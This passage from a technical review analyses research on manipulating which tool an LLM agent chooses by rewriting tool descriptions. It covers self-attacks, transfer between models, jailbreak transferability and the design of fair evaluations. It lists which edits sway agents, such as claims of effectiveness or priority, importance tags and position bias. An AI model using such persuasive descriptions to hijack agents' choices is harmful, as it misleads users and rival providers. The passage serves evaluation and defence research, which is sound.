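To check whether chance could explain the combined result, Żatuchin shuffled which chooser counted as each writer's own model. Of the 120 possible arrangements, 17 gave an advantage at least as large as the real one. The test would have detected a true advantage of five points 97% of the time, but an advantage of two or three points remains possible. All five models date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin worked from the original study's public counts. He runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, which he declares as a competing interest.

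He also applied the method to a 2024 experiment by Tan and colleagues, in which four models answered questions using either a retrieved passage or one written by a model. The own-model advantage was 14.8 points. But a model's own passage contains the answer it would give without the passage, so the advantage could again come from agreement with the content instead of from the style. Passages by a model from the same family had nearly as large an advantage.

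*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that models screening job applicants favoured résumés they had written over human-written ones, even after controlling for quality. As with products, a comparison with human writing alone can't show whether a model prefers its own text or model-written text in general.

### From judging to choosing tools

In ToolTweak, the competing tools kept their original descriptions. A general preference for model-written text would therefore have helped every attacker model, and might explain part of the large gain from the first rewrite. It wouldn't explain why a model's own description worked better on it than descriptions written by other models.

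The self-preference seen in judging might be weaker in tool choice, or absent. A judge compares two versions of the same content and picks the better one, whereas an agent has to find a tool that fits the user's request and fill in its parameters, so relevance and the schema may matter more than style. Tool descriptions are also short, which leaves less room for a recognisable style, although ToolTweak's attack made them much longer.

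The judging studies mostly used text that models wrote under ordinary instructions. ToolTweak's attacker was instructed to persuade, and the loop then selected among its attempts, so the final text may be far from the model's usual style. Predictability also depends on context. Wataoka and colleagues calculated how predictable an answer was given the question, but in a tool prompt the descriptions come before the question.

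Style plays some role in judging. Żatuchin, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) reduced self-preference by a third to a half in *Beyond the Surface* by rewriting both answers in one style. They name agent tasks among those that still need study.

A tool-choice experiment by Sneh and colleagues bears on this indirectly. The victim rewrote every tool's description in neutral language before choosing, which put the rivals' descriptions in its own words too. GPT-OSS still chose the target 63.3% of the time, compared with 73.6% without the rewriting, so something other than its prose style must account for most of the target's gain. It could be the factual claims in the description, or the tool's name, which the rewriting left unchanged. DeepSeek's rate fell much further, from 81.6% to 48.6%, but the rewriting also removed opinions and sales language, so the fall doesn't measure self-preference.

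In the SEEM experiments, ChatGPT's rewrite of a tool's description made GPT-3.5 use the tool less, although both models come from the same developer. SEEM's own edits were not written by a model, yet they worked far better on the model they were tuned on than on others. Feedback from the target model alone can therefore produce a large advantage, at least when the search tests every small edit.

### A two-by-two experiment

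To separate the explanations, researchers would have to change the writer and the feedback model independently while keeping the victim fixed. Let $V$ be the victim, $B$ an outside attacker and $N$ a stand-in that supplies feedback:

| | Feedback from $V$ | Feedback from $N$ |
|---|---|---|
| $V$ writes | $R(V, V, V)$ | $R(V, N, V)$ |
| $B$ writes | $R(B, V, V)$ | $R(B, N, V)$ |

All four searches should start from the same description and run for the same number of rounds, and the final test on $V$ should use held-out queries. $B$ and $N$ should come from different model families than $V$. According to Żatuchin, *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges gave models from their own family an extra 3.4 to 8.4 points, even though they never scored their own output. An outside attacker from the victim's family could similarly share part of the advantage the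 experiment is meant to measure.

The authorship effect is the average gain from having $V$ write the description instead of $B$:

$$E_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[R(V,V,V) - R(B,V,V) + R(V,N,V) - R(B,N,V)\big]$$

The feedback effect is the average gain from using $V$'s choices instead of $N$'s:

$$E_F = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[R(V,V,V) - R(V,N,V) + R(B,V,V) - R(B,N,V)\big]$$

The interaction is the amount by which $V$'s feedback helps $V$ as a writer more than it helps $B$:

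$$I = \big[R(V,V,V) - R(V,N,V)\big] - \big[R(B,V,V) - R(B,N,V)\big]$$

Feedback fitting predicts a large $E_F$ and an $E_A$ near zero, while self-preference predicts the opposite. A positive interaction would mean that a model uses feedback especially well when it comes from a copy of itself.

The interaction could also be negative. Panickssery and colleagues describe a case with no attacker, in which one model improves its output using scores from a similar model. The first model could ignore the scores and aim directly at what both models treat as good. If $V$ did the same when writing for itself, its feedback would be less useful to itself than to $B$, which can't predict $V$'s choices as well. This would raise $E_A$ even if $V$ didn't favour its own style, so a high $E_A$ alone wouldn't prove that style was the cause. Having another model rewrite all the finished descriptions in one style,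 without changing their claims, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

These selection rates are invented:

| | Feedback from $V$ | Feedback from $N$ |
|---|---|---|
| $V$ writes | 62% | 50% |
| $B$ writes | 54% | 46% |

The authorship effect is the average of 8 and 4, or 6 points. The feedback effect is the average of 12 and 8, or 10 points, and the interaction is 4 points. The self-attack beats the outsider's transfer attack by 16 points, which is the sum of the two effects. ToolTweak's transfer test compares only these two attacks, with one outside model as both $B$ and $N$, so it can't separate the authorship effect from the feedback effect.

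The 6-point authorship effect still isn't evidence of self-preference, because $V$ may write better descriptions than $B$. To check, the researchers could test the same four descriptions on another model, $Q$, that had no part in the optimisation. Suppose that on $Q$, $V$'s descriptions also beat $B$'s by 5 points, and the descriptions tuned on $V$ beat those tuned on $N$ by 2. Subtracting these from the effects on $V$ leaves an authorship effect of 1 point and a feedback effect of 8 that are specific to $V$. Feedback fitting would then be the better explanation. The subtraction is reliable only if neither victim's score is close to 0% or 100%.

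One tool would not be enough, because at selection rates near 50%, 100 queries per cell give a standard error of about 5 points for $E_A$ and $E_F$ and 10 for $I$. Fifty tools would reduce these errors to about 0.7 and 1.4 points if the results were independent, but random variation between searches would increase them. With searches as long as ToolTweak's, each tool would need 4,000 agent calls for optimisation and 800 for the final tests on $V$ and $Q$.

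Repeating the experiment with more models would help more than adding queries. Żatuchin calculated the chance of detecting a five-point own-model advantage when every model is paired, as writer, with every model as chooser. With five models, going from 200 to 3,000 trials per pair raises that chance from 66% to 85%. With eight models, 200 trials per pair give an 86% chance.

### Parts of the experiment that already exist

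Jailbreaking research covers attacks refined using the target's own responses. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target this way. Stronger attacker models succeeded more often on average, which is a good reason to correct for attacker skill before attributing a self-attack's success to self-preference. The study can't show how much feedback from the target itself helps, because it included no searches guided by another model's responses for comparison.

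ToolHijacker has two tables on tool selection for the task about images of space. Together they contain three of the four cells for seven victim models, if Llama-3.3-70B wrote the descriptions whenever the feedback model changed.

| Victim | Llama-3.3-70B writes and gives feedback | Llama-3.3-70B writes, victim gives feedback | Victim writes, Llama-3.3-70B gives feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 95% | 100% | 98% |
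| Llama-3-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3-70B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86% | 100% | 43% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 87% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | 97.0% | 98.1% | 87.9% |

With Llama-3.3-70B as the writer, switching to the victim's feedback raised the average by 1.1 points. With Llama-3.3-70B's feedback, having the victim write its own description lowered the average by 9.1 points, entirely because of Haiku and GPT-3.5. These results show no sign that victims favour their own writing, though most of the others are too close to 100% to show such a preference.

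The results don't include any self-attacks. Haiku's would be the most informative, because its own description did so badly with Llama-3.3-70B's feedback. If Haiku did much better with its own feedback, the interaction could be large. All seven self-attacks, including the final tests, would take about 800 model calls if each search were as short as the 12-call one that Shi and colleagues reported.

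## Why some descriptions transfer and others do not

A description can work on a model that wasn't used to optimise it only if it contains something that model also responds to. Claims of quality seem to shift most models' choices in the same direction, while wording that happens to suit the feedback model may have no effect on others. The gap in ability between attacker and victim could also matter, as it clearly does in jailbreaking, but the evidence from tool choice is much more mixed.

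### Claims that many models respond to

The cleanest evidence comes from text that nobody tuned on any model. It appears in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, an earlier version of the paper that supplied ToolTweak's four fixed sentences of praise. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave agents pairs of tools with the same function and inputs, where one description had an added or reworded passage. They ran every pair in both orders because GPT-4.1 used the first of two identical tools in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%.

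The figures combine results from all ten models tested, three from OpenAI and seven smaller ones with seven or eight billion parameters. They show how often the agent called each tool with correct arguments. An agent could call both tools or neither, so the rows don't add up to 100%.

| Edit to the description | Edited tool | Original tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claims of effectiveness or priority | 81.8% | 7.3% |
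| Claim of active maintenance | 61.8% | 30.5% |
| Name of a well-known company or person | 55.1% | 39.4% |
| Usage example | 53.2% | 31.5% |
| Popularity figure, such as a number of users | 51.8% | 43.6% |
| Longer text | 48.1% | 39.0% |
| More professional tone | 46.6% | 44.0% |

Every edit helped on average, but the size of the effect depended on the model. Naming a company or public figure increased a tool's use by up to 44% with GPT-4.1, but by no more than 6% with Qwen2.5-7B. A plain statement that the tool was maintained made GPT-4.1 use it almost five times as often as the original, but had practically no effect on Qwen. Usage examples had a larger effect on Qwen than on GPT-4.1.

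These differences could make descriptions transfer better in one direction than the other. A search guided by GPT-4.1 might keep a company name that has no effect on Qwen, while a search guided by Qwen would not select for it. Both searches would probably keep claims that the tool is effective, and those claims should work on both models.

Sneh and colleagues tried their fixed sentences of praise, written without feedback from any of the victim models, on all six ToolTweak victims. The average selection rate was 65.0%, compared with 55.8% for the descriptions each model had optimised for itself. The rates for the fixed sentences ranged from 38.1% on Llama 3.1 to 89.5% on Grok 3 Mini. Shared cues can explain why selection rates moved in the same direction for all six models, but not why they moved so much further for some than for others.

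The models probably share cues because developers train them on much of the same public text and teach all of them to follow instructions. A direct test would require training models on different data and comparing their choices, which would be expensive.

### Similar representations

Jailbreaking research offers a way to measure how similar two models are. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) compares the internal representations of 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. These representations are the lists of numbers a model computes from a prompt before producing its answer.

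They gave each model the same 10,000 harmless prompts and found, for each prompt, the 100 others with the closest representations. The similarity of models $A$ and $B$ is the overlap between these sets of neighbours:

$$\text{similarity}(A, B) = \frac{|G_A \cap G_B|}{|G_A \cup G_B|}$$

$G_A$ contains every pair of a prompt and one of its neighbours in model $A$. A similarity of 1 means both models group the prompts the same way.

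To measure transfer, the researchers applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and collected ten answers per prompt from each model. They then checked how well a jailbreak's average score on one model predicted whether it would succeed on another. The prediction was never poor for highly similar models, but ranged from poor to good for dissimilar ones. This relationship was stronger when both models had at least 14 billion parameters.

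Angell and colleagues also made models more similar by training one to imitate another's answers to harmless instructions. In one case, this raised the similarity of a Qwen model to a Gemma model from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs tested, jailbreaks that were strong on the imitating model then transferred better to the model it had imitated. This is stronger evidence that similarity aids transfer than the correlation alone, although the training could also have changed other things about the model. The gains in transfer did not closely follow the gains in similarity over time.

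*One Leak Away* (2025) predicted whether a jailbreak would transfer to a fine-tuned model, using only the representations of its pretrained base model. For models derived from Llama-2-7B, the predictions were right at least about 75% of the time. How good that is depends on how often the jailbreaks transferred. If 75% of them did, always predicting success would also be right 75% of the time.

The similarity measure uses harmless prompts, so it could apply to tool choice with little change. Other parts of the research carry over less well. Angell and colleagues counted a jailbreak as successful if the best of ten answers scored high enough, whereas a tool description has to get its tool chosen across many queries. A jailbreak also has to overcome a model's training to refuse, and Angell and colleagues note that transfer is especially unreliable against heavily safety-tuned models, citing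 *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* by Meade, Patel and Reddy and a 2024 study of image jailbreaks by Schaeffer and colleagues. Tool descriptions should not face this obstacle, because an agent choosing between weather tools has nothing to refuse.

The tool-choice results partly fit the similarity explanation. SEEM's edits transferred much better between Vicuna and Llama-8B than from either to GPT-3.5, and Vicuna is based on an earlier Llama model. But ToolHijacker's gradient-based text, tuned on Llama-2-7B, worked far better on Llama-3-8B than on Llama-3-70B. Models in the same family don't necessarily have similar representations, and Angell and colleagues included no Llama 2 models. Researchers could settle this by directly measuring the similarity of the Llama and Vicuna models, whose weights are public.

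### Text that fits the feedback model too closely

A search that tries many descriptions and keeps the highest scorer will favour whatever raised the score, including things that matter only in that search. A simple model separates the parts:

$$S(d) = c(d) + m_F(d) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u(d, x_i)$$

A description $d$ has score $S(d)$. Its general appeal to models is $c(d)$, and its extra appeal to the feedback model $F$ is $m_F(d)$. Each test case $x_i$ consists of a query and a set of rival tools, and $u(d, x_i)$ is how well the description happens to suit that case. With a new victim and new cases, the attacker can rely only on $c(d)$.

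If the three parts vary independently between descriptions and roughly follow normal distributions, the share of the winner's lead that should carry over is

$$\frac{\sigma_c^2}{\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_m^2 + \sigma_u^2 / n}$$

where each $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one part. Suppose, for illustration, that the variances are 4 for general appeal, 2 for appeal to the feedback model and 10 for fit to a single case. With one test case, 25% of the lead carries over. With five cases, 50% does. Even with unlimited cases, the share can't exceed 67%, because every case uses the same feedback model.

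Changing the queries and rival tools during optimisation helps because a phrase that wins only against one competitor, or only for one wording of the weather query, loses its advantage when the case changes. But a phrase that works on the feedback model in every case remains, and an attacker could remove it only by changing the feedback model too. In the example, two feedback models with five different cases each would also give 67%. TSA, ToolHijacker and SEEM each use one feedback model per search.

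ToolHijacker's gradient-based version did far better on GPT-4o when the search used seven invented queries instead of one, even though the feedback model stayed the same. The version that rewrites whole sentences benefited little from the extra queries, perhaps because its search stops after a round or two and has little opportunity to overfit.

The evidence on rotation itself is weaker. TSA rotates its queries and unrelated tools during optimisation, and it lost about 6 points on new victims, compared with about 11 for ToolHijacker. But the two attacks differ in many other ways, and TSA's ablation doesn't isolate rotation. TSA can also return a description that won in only one case, which undoes part of the benefit of rotation.

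AMA is a useful comparison because it normally scores each tool over a fixed set of queries. In tests by Dai and colleagues, its success rate averaged 63.5% on the known model, Llama-3.3-70B, and about 64.6% on the four new ones. They describe AMA's results on new models as modest and suggest that TSA's more detailed feedback produces better descriptions. That may explain why TSA scores higher overall, but AMA's success rate was no higher on the known model, so an attack can transfer fully without rotation. In the model above, a large fixed set of cases would have the same effect as a changing one.

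SEEM is the clearest case of overfitting to a model. Chen and colleagues gave its search a budget of 2,000 for word changes and another 2,000 for letter changes, and the feedback model's response guided every step. Some of those changes are misspellings, and models split words into tokens differently, so a misspelling that helps on one model could easily be useless on another.

When Chen and colleagues moved text tuned on Vicuna or Llama to GPT-3.5, it selected the tool less often than before the attack. Overfitting alone doesn't explain this, because it would only remove the advantage. The edits must also have made the description worse for GPT-3.5, for example by making it harder to read. In the terms of the model, the search raised $m_F(d)$ while lowering $c(d)$. An attack that writes ordinary sentences is less likely to lower $c(d)$.

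### When attacker and victim differ in ability

The most thorough study of how models' ability affects jailbreaking is *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, by Panfilov and colleagues. They tested 22 attacker models and 29 targets in more than 600 pairs, using four jailbreaking methods in which one model writes prompts for another. Many models refuse to help with such attacks, so the researchers first fine-tuned the attackers not to refuse. Each attacker got up to about 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests.

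They measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, and defined the gap between attacker $a$ and target $t$ as

$$\delta = \operatorname{logit}(a) - \operatorname{logit}(t), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $a$ and $t$ stand for the two models' scores. For each target, they then fitted a line:

$$\operatorname{logit}(\text{success rate}) = k\,\delta + b$$

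The slope $k$ is how strongly success depends on the gap, and $b$ sets the success rate when the two models are equally able. On the percentage scale, the line becomes an S-shaped curve. For Llama-3.1-8B, which scores 0.41 on MMLU-Pro, the fitted values are $k = 1.45$ and $b = -0.43$. They imply these success rates:

| Attacker's MMLU-Pro score | Predicted success on Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 13% |
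| 0.41 | 39% |
| 0.60 | 67% |

In a self-attack, the attacker and victim have the same score, so $\delta = 0$ and the prediction depends only on $b$, which varies widely between models. The predicted success rate is about 2% for Llama-2-7B and 95% for Qwen-2.5-32B. The line fits Llama-2-7B poorly, but the difference between the two models is far too large for the poor fit to explain. Panfilov and colleagues attribute the early Llama models' resistance to attack to their safety training.

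As models improve, a self-attack therefore changes the attacker and the victim together. A new model may write much better attacks and be much harder to attack, and the score could stay the same. It would change only if $b$ changed. To measure the effect of improving one, researchers have to keep the other fixed. Even pairing a model with its own copy in this study wouldn't be a strict self-attack, because fine-tuning changed the attacker's weights. For Qwen-2.5-32B, fine-tuning also raised the MMLU-Pro score from 0.56 to 0.60.

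The finding about attackers seems to carry over roughly to tool choice. In ToolTweak, newer models wrote the more transferable descriptions, and in ToolHijacker's tests, Llama-2-7B wrote by far the weakest descriptions. Panfilov and colleagues also found that attackers' success correlated more strongly with their scores in subjects such as psychology than with their scores in science and engineering. The same pattern would make sense for persuasive tool descriptions, although nobody has shown that either skill causes the other.

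The finding about victims applies less clearly to tool choice. TSA's descriptions, written by Qwen3-8B, worked as well on GPT-5 as on Llama-3.3-70B. If tool choice followed the jailbreaking curve, Qwen3-8B should have had great difficulty influencing GPT-5, a far more capable model. In ToolTweak, DeepSeek was easier to influence than the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, whichever model wrote the description.

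SEEM's direct attacks fit the idea that more capable models are harder to influence. They raised use of the target tool by at least 60 points on Vicuna-7B and Llama-8B, but by less than ten on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The type of edit may explain the difference, because a capable model can understand a description despite a misspelling or an odd choice of word. The same ability could make the model more likely to take into account a claim that a tool is well maintained. Consistent with this, GPT-4.1 responded more strongly than Qwen2.5-7B to maintenance claims and company names. That comparison involves only two models, which also differ in training.

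Recognising a harmful request helps a model resist a jailbreak. Tool choice is likely to be different, because the request is harmless and the agent is supposed to rely on the descriptions. A more capable agent might notice that a claim has no support, but only if it treats the description as advertising rather than documentation.

### Victims more susceptible than the feedback model

Dai and colleagues tested transfer on two benchmarks, TSABench and MetaTool. On both, the success rate of ToolHijacker's descriptions was 5.7 points higher on GPT-5 than on Llama-3.3-70B, the feedback model used to optimise them. Overfitting and the jailbreaking curve both predict a lower success rate on GPT-5. Similar representations in the two models could explain why the descriptions transferred well, but not why they succeeded more often on GPT-5 than on Llama-3.3-70B.

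Shared cues can explain why descriptions optimised against Llama succeed more often on GPT-5, if GPT-5 responds to those cues more strongly. The search only needs a feedback model sensitive enough to distinguish good descriptions from bad ones, not the most sensitive model. GPT-5 is also better at finding tools that fit the query, so it picks unrelated tools less often and chooses the attacker's tool or the legitimate one more often. Success rates alone can't separate these explanations.

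Nobody tuned the importance tag on any model, so it should help measure how sensitive each model is to prominent signals. On MetaTool, GPT-5 chose the tagged tool 76.6% of the time and Llama 44.6%. Dai and colleagues suggest that reasoning models such as GPT-5 may be more sensitive to such signals. But on TSABench, Llama chose the tagged tool slightly more often than GPT-5. Qwen3.8-27B chose it 61.7% of the time on MetaTool and 29.1% on TSABench.

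Both of Qwen's tests used the same model and tag, so no fixed property of the model can explain a difference of more than 30 points. The tools and queries must have changed how much the tag mattered. A description that transfers well to a new model in one tool library may therefore do much worse on the same model in another library.

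## What a self-attack score says about a model's robustness

A high self-attack score is good evidence that a model is vulnerable, because the model's own descriptions were enough to cause a large shift in its choices. A low score is much weaker evidence of robustness, because the model may just write unpersuasive descriptions.

A model's vulnerability can be defined as the highest selection rate that any permitted name and description could reach on it:

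$$W(M) = \max_{t}\, S_M(t)$$

Here $S_M(t)$ is the rate at which $M$ chooses a tool with the text $t$. A self-attack finds one such text, so apart from measurement error its score is a lower limit on $W(M)$. Ranking models by self-attack score therefore ranks them by these lower limits, and some may be much further below $W(M)$ than others.

### The case for the test

Self-attacks are easy to run because evaluators need access to only one model. Evaluators also don't have to choose an attacker, a choice that could bias the comparison. If GPT-4o wrote the descriptions for every victim, for example, other OpenAI models might score differently from the rest for reasons unrelated to robustness. In a self-attack, every model goes through the same loop, with the same instructions and number of rounds.

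The feedback also comes directly from the victim, so the attack loses no effectiveness from being transferred from another model. The attacker gets stronger as the victim improves, while a fixed attacker from 2024 would gradually become a poor test of newer models. But scores are hard to compare between versions because the attacker and victim both change.

Having every model attack itself doesn't make the test equally hard for each one. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ask when it makes sense to compare two attack success rates. They write about jailbreaks, but their first condition, that the two rates must estimate comparable quantities, applies here too. In their medical analogy, a new drug isn't shown to be better just because its patients' two-year survival rate is higher than the three-year rate under the old drug.

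Self-attack scores are hard to compare across models because the attacker changes along with the victim. In ToolTweak, GPT-OSS chose tools it had described itself 73.6% of the time, while Llama 3.1 chose tools it had described itself 34.0% of the time. These figures are comparable as measures of how often a provider could get its tool chosen using only the agent's own model to write the description. That is rarely the important question, because a real provider can use any model.

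### Four fixed sentences against ten rounds

In ToolTweak, Sneh and colleagues tested this directly by adding the same four sentences of praise to each target tool's original description and measuring how often each victim model chose the tool.

| Victim | Self-attack | Fixed sentences | Difference in points | Rank by self-attack | Rank by fixed sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 81.6% | 68.7% | −12.9 | 1 | 3 |
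| GPT-OSS 20B | 73.6% | 76.4% | +2.8 | 2 | 2 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 50.7% | 89.5% | +38.8 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 48.7% | 56.1% | +7.4 | 4 | 5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 45.9% | 61.3% | +15.4 | 5 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.0% | 38.1% | +4.1 | 6 | 6 |

The fixed sentences did better than the self-attack on five of the six models. Grok 3 Mini looks moderately susceptible in the self-attack, where it achieved 38% of the largest possible gain. The fixed sentences achieved 87%, which makes Grok the most susceptible of the six. Its lower self-attack score must therefore be largely because the descriptions it wrote were less effective.

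The rank correlation between the two tests, where 1 means the same order and 0 no relationship, is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 10}{6 \times 35} \approx 0.71$$

where $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks and $n$ is the number of models. With only six models, two unrelated rankings would agree at least this well about 7% of the time. Llama comes last in both tests, and descriptions by other models didn't work well on it either, so its low self-attack score probably does reflect a victim that is hard to influence.

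The fixed sentences beat the self-attack despite several disadvantages. They left the tool's name unchanged, whereas the self-attack could change it, and they used no feedback. Their score also presumably comes from a single measurement, since there was nothing to revise, while the self-attack score is the best of ten.

The comparison puts the self-attack at a disadvantage in one respect. Sneh and colleagues instructed the attacker model to write plausible text whose bias would survive rewording, a precaution that matters only if the agent's software rewrites descriptions. Blunter instructions might have produced higher scores in this undefended test. A low self-attack score can therefore result from the attacker's instructions as well as a lack of skill.

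### A fixed text can mislead too

The four sentences are a shortened version of an edit by Faghih and colleagues, which also included a lengthened description and a usage example. With the full edit, GPT-4.1 used the edited tool about 12 times as often as the original, and Qwen2.5-7B about 11 times as often. With only a single sentence claiming that the tool was effective and should take priority, the ratios were about 7.5 for GPT-4.1 and 7.8 for Qwen2.5-7B.

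The combined edit beat the single sentence on only half of the ten models that Faghih and colleagues tested. The single sentence had its largest advantage on o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, which used the edited tools in 87.2% of cases and the originals in none. With the combined edit, those figures were 45.4% and 37.8%, so an evaluator who tried only that edit would have concluded that o4-mini was hard to influence.

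Some of the sentences may also have no effect on a particular victim. Company names had little effect on Qwen2.5-7B and claims about the number of users had none, so the sentences about effectiveness and maintenance probably account for most of the effect on that model.

A score from a fixed attack text is also only a lower limit on vulnerability, but the attack is the same for every victim. If one version of a model chooses the edited tool 80% of the time and the next version 50%, the change must come from the victim or its settings. However, a developer could train a model to ignore a few well-known sentences without making it more robust to others, so a public baseline will become less useful over time.

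### The best of ten rounds

Because ToolTweak reports the best of ten rounds, luck inflates its scores. If the true rate in every round is $p$ and each round uses $n$ queries, then for ten independent rounds the expected maximum is roughly

$$p + 1.54\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The square root is the standard error of one round, and 1.54 is the average maximum of ten draws from a standard normal distribution. With 100 queries per round, a true rate of 20% has a standard error of 4 points and becomes the 26% mentioned earlier. A true rate of 50% would become about 58%. With 25 queries per round, a true rate of 20% would become about 32%.

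Real rounds aren't independent, because a query that happens to suit the target tool tends to do so every time the agent answers it. If the random errors in any two rounds have a correlation of $r$, the expected excess is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-r}$, so a correlation of 0.75 would halve it, from about 6 points to 3.

The excess also depends on how evenly the agent uses the tools. A tool that it always or never chooses has no random variation to exploit. Five tools with very unequal selection rates that average 20% will therefore show a smaller excess than five tools that are each chosen 20% of the time.

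The formula also leaves out fitting to the test queries, which ToolTweak's instructions explicitly ask the attacker model to do.

Repeated attempts inflate success rates far more in jailbreaking. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a comparison in which one method succeeded on 89% of requests with 392 attempts per request, and another succeeded on 31% with one. With a 1% chance of success per attempt, 392 independent attempts would succeed at least once 98% of the time. They also submitted unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2 7B at a high temperature, trying each request 50 times, and at least one attempt succeeded for 83% of them. The best of 17 jailbreaking methods in an earlier study had reached 88%, although with a different judge.

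ToolTweak's inflation is much smaller because the score for each of its ten attempts is averaged over 100 choices. But even this inflation could easily account for the 2-point gap between Grok and Gemini.

### A criterion that useless rewrites would meet

ToolTweak counts an attack as successful if the best rate among ten candidates, including the original description, is higher than the original's rate. Attacks can easily meet this criterion by luck. If rewriting made no difference, the original would have a one-in-ten chance of scoring highest, so 90% of attacks would count as successes. Ties lower this to about 88% if the rounds are independent, the true rate is 20% and each round has 100 queries.

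Correlation between the rounds doesn't fix this unless it produces many more ties. All ten candidates have the same advantages and disadvantages, so the original is still no more likely to win than any other. If the agent's answers never varied, every round would tie and no useless rewrite would count as a success.

A stricter test would run the winning description and the original on 100 new queries each. At rates near 20%, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of about 5.7 points, so a gain of more than 11 points would be hard to explain by chance. This would add 200 agent calls per tool, or 10,000 for all 50 tools, to the 50,000 calls for the attacks.

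### Scores on held-out queries

ToolHijacker's results suggest how far a score can fall on new queries. Its gradient-free search succeeds when the malicious tool wins on all five invented queries, a feedback score of 100%. On held-out queries, the self-attack by Llama-3.3-70B scored 99.71% and 89.00% in tests by Shi and colleagues, and 82.97% and 75.17% in tests by Dai and colleagues. If all the searches succeeded, scores therefore fell by between 0.3 and 25 points. Overfitting to the queries may not account for the whole drop, because the competing tools also changed and the retriever sometimes left out the attacker's tool on ToolBench. ToolTweak's scores should fall less, because a description has to do well on 100 queries rather than five, but a new test is needed to confirm this.

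The number of held-out queries can make a result look more precise than it is. TSA's detection rates are consistent with 47 descriptions, so its 141 test cases probably include three queries for each. If an agent always made the same choice on all three queries for a description, the standard error of TSA's 88.65% would be 4.6 points, compared with 2.7 for 141 independent cases. Adding queries for the same descriptions can't reduce the standard error below the limit set by the number of descriptions.

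### If the attacker model refuses

A model with strong safety training might refuse to write text meant to manipulate an agent. In a self-attack, the original tool description would then stay in place and the score would remain near its baseline, just as it would if the victim had resisted an attack.

Suppose a model refuses to write descriptions for 15 of 50 tools, whose scores stay at 20%, and raises the other 35 to 70%. Its average score is 55%. If it had written all 50 descriptions with the same success, the average would have been 70%. The 15-point difference comes from the refusals, not from how the model chooses tools, and a provider could avoid them by using another model to write the descriptions.

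The published tests show little sign of models refusing to write attack descriptions. Sneh and colleagues report no refusals, although their instructions openly ask for biased descriptions. In ToolHijacker's tests, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o all wrote descriptions that worked on most victims. Newer models could behave differently. Whether a model complies may also depend on how the instructions are worded, because a request for persuasive product copy resembles ordinary marketing work.

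The attacker models in ToolTweak sometimes repeated themselves or broke the required format, and the published algorithm has no step for handling refusals or invalid replies. Evaluators should therefore count the rounds that produced no usable new text and report refusals separately.

Fine-tuning the attacker not to refuse, as Panfilov and colleagues did for jailbreaks, would not work here because the test would no longer be a strict self-attack.

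### Position and name bias

A model can also get a low score because descriptions have little effect on which tool it chooses. Suppose an agent always calls the first of five tools. If the list is in random order, it will choose the target about 20% of the time, however persuasive the target's description is. The agent would look perfectly robust, but a provider who controlled the order could list its own tool first and receive every call.

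In a less extreme case, half the choices depend only on position, and the description wins 90% of the rest. The selection rate is then

$$0.5 \times 20\% + 0.5 \times 90\% = 55\%$$

Blankenstein and colleagues tested models without any attack and found large position bias in most of them. The share of an agent's calls that would have to move to another position for all five positions to be used equally ranged from 17% for Qwen3 235B to 50% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Shuffling the list stops this bias from favouring one tool, but the bias still weakens the effect of the description.

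The dilution varies. Blankenstein and colleagues found that position mattered more when no tool clearly stood out, and DeepSeek had both the weakest preferences between tools and the strongest position bias. A persuasive description makes one tool stand out, which may be why a DeepSeek model still reached 81.6% in ToolTweak.

Evaluators can check for position bias without running more trials by reporting the selection rate separately for each position of the target tool. If the rate is near 100% when the target is listed first and near zero elsewhere, the low average comes from position bias.

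A tool's name can also bias the model's choice. Faghih and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B two tools that were identical except that their names ended in "1" and "2". It used the first correctly in 76.7% of cases and the second in none. Sneh and colleagues found that Qwen chose the tool numbered 1 in 72.6% of cases, averaged over both orders, so it must have chosen that tool at least 45% of the time even when it came second. If the tool numbered 1 always came first in the test by Faghih and colleagues, their result combines position and name bias.

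Faghih and colleagues gave the edited tool the number 2 in their main experiments. If a model tends to choose the tool numbered 1, this would understate the effect of the edit. A cleaner design would also swap the numbers, giving four arrangements for each pair.

ToolTweak differs because it lets the attacker choose the tool's name, so a better name is a legitimate part of the attack. But a comparison with an attack that changes only the description should include a version of the self-attack that keeps the original name, so that readers can see how much of the gain came from renaming.

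### When the same model gives different answers

Sneh and colleagues set the victim's temperature to 0 and, where the provider allowed it, used a fixed random seed. They note that commercial services can still give different answers to the same input, as can models that route text through different expert subnetworks.

This kind of variation seems small in averages over many tools. Blankenstein and colleagues ran their experiment three times at temperature 0.5, and the standard deviation of their measure of preference between tools was below one percentage point for six of seven models and 2.2 points for GPT-3.5. A single tool's score can vary more, and a best-of-ten search will select the favourable variations.

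A bigger risk is that the model changes while its name stays the same. In early runs, Blankenstein and colleagues saw unusually large variation in DeepSeek's choices for some tasks. They were using a general address that always served the latest version, and one run took place after an unannounced update. They discarded the results and repeated the runs with a single version.

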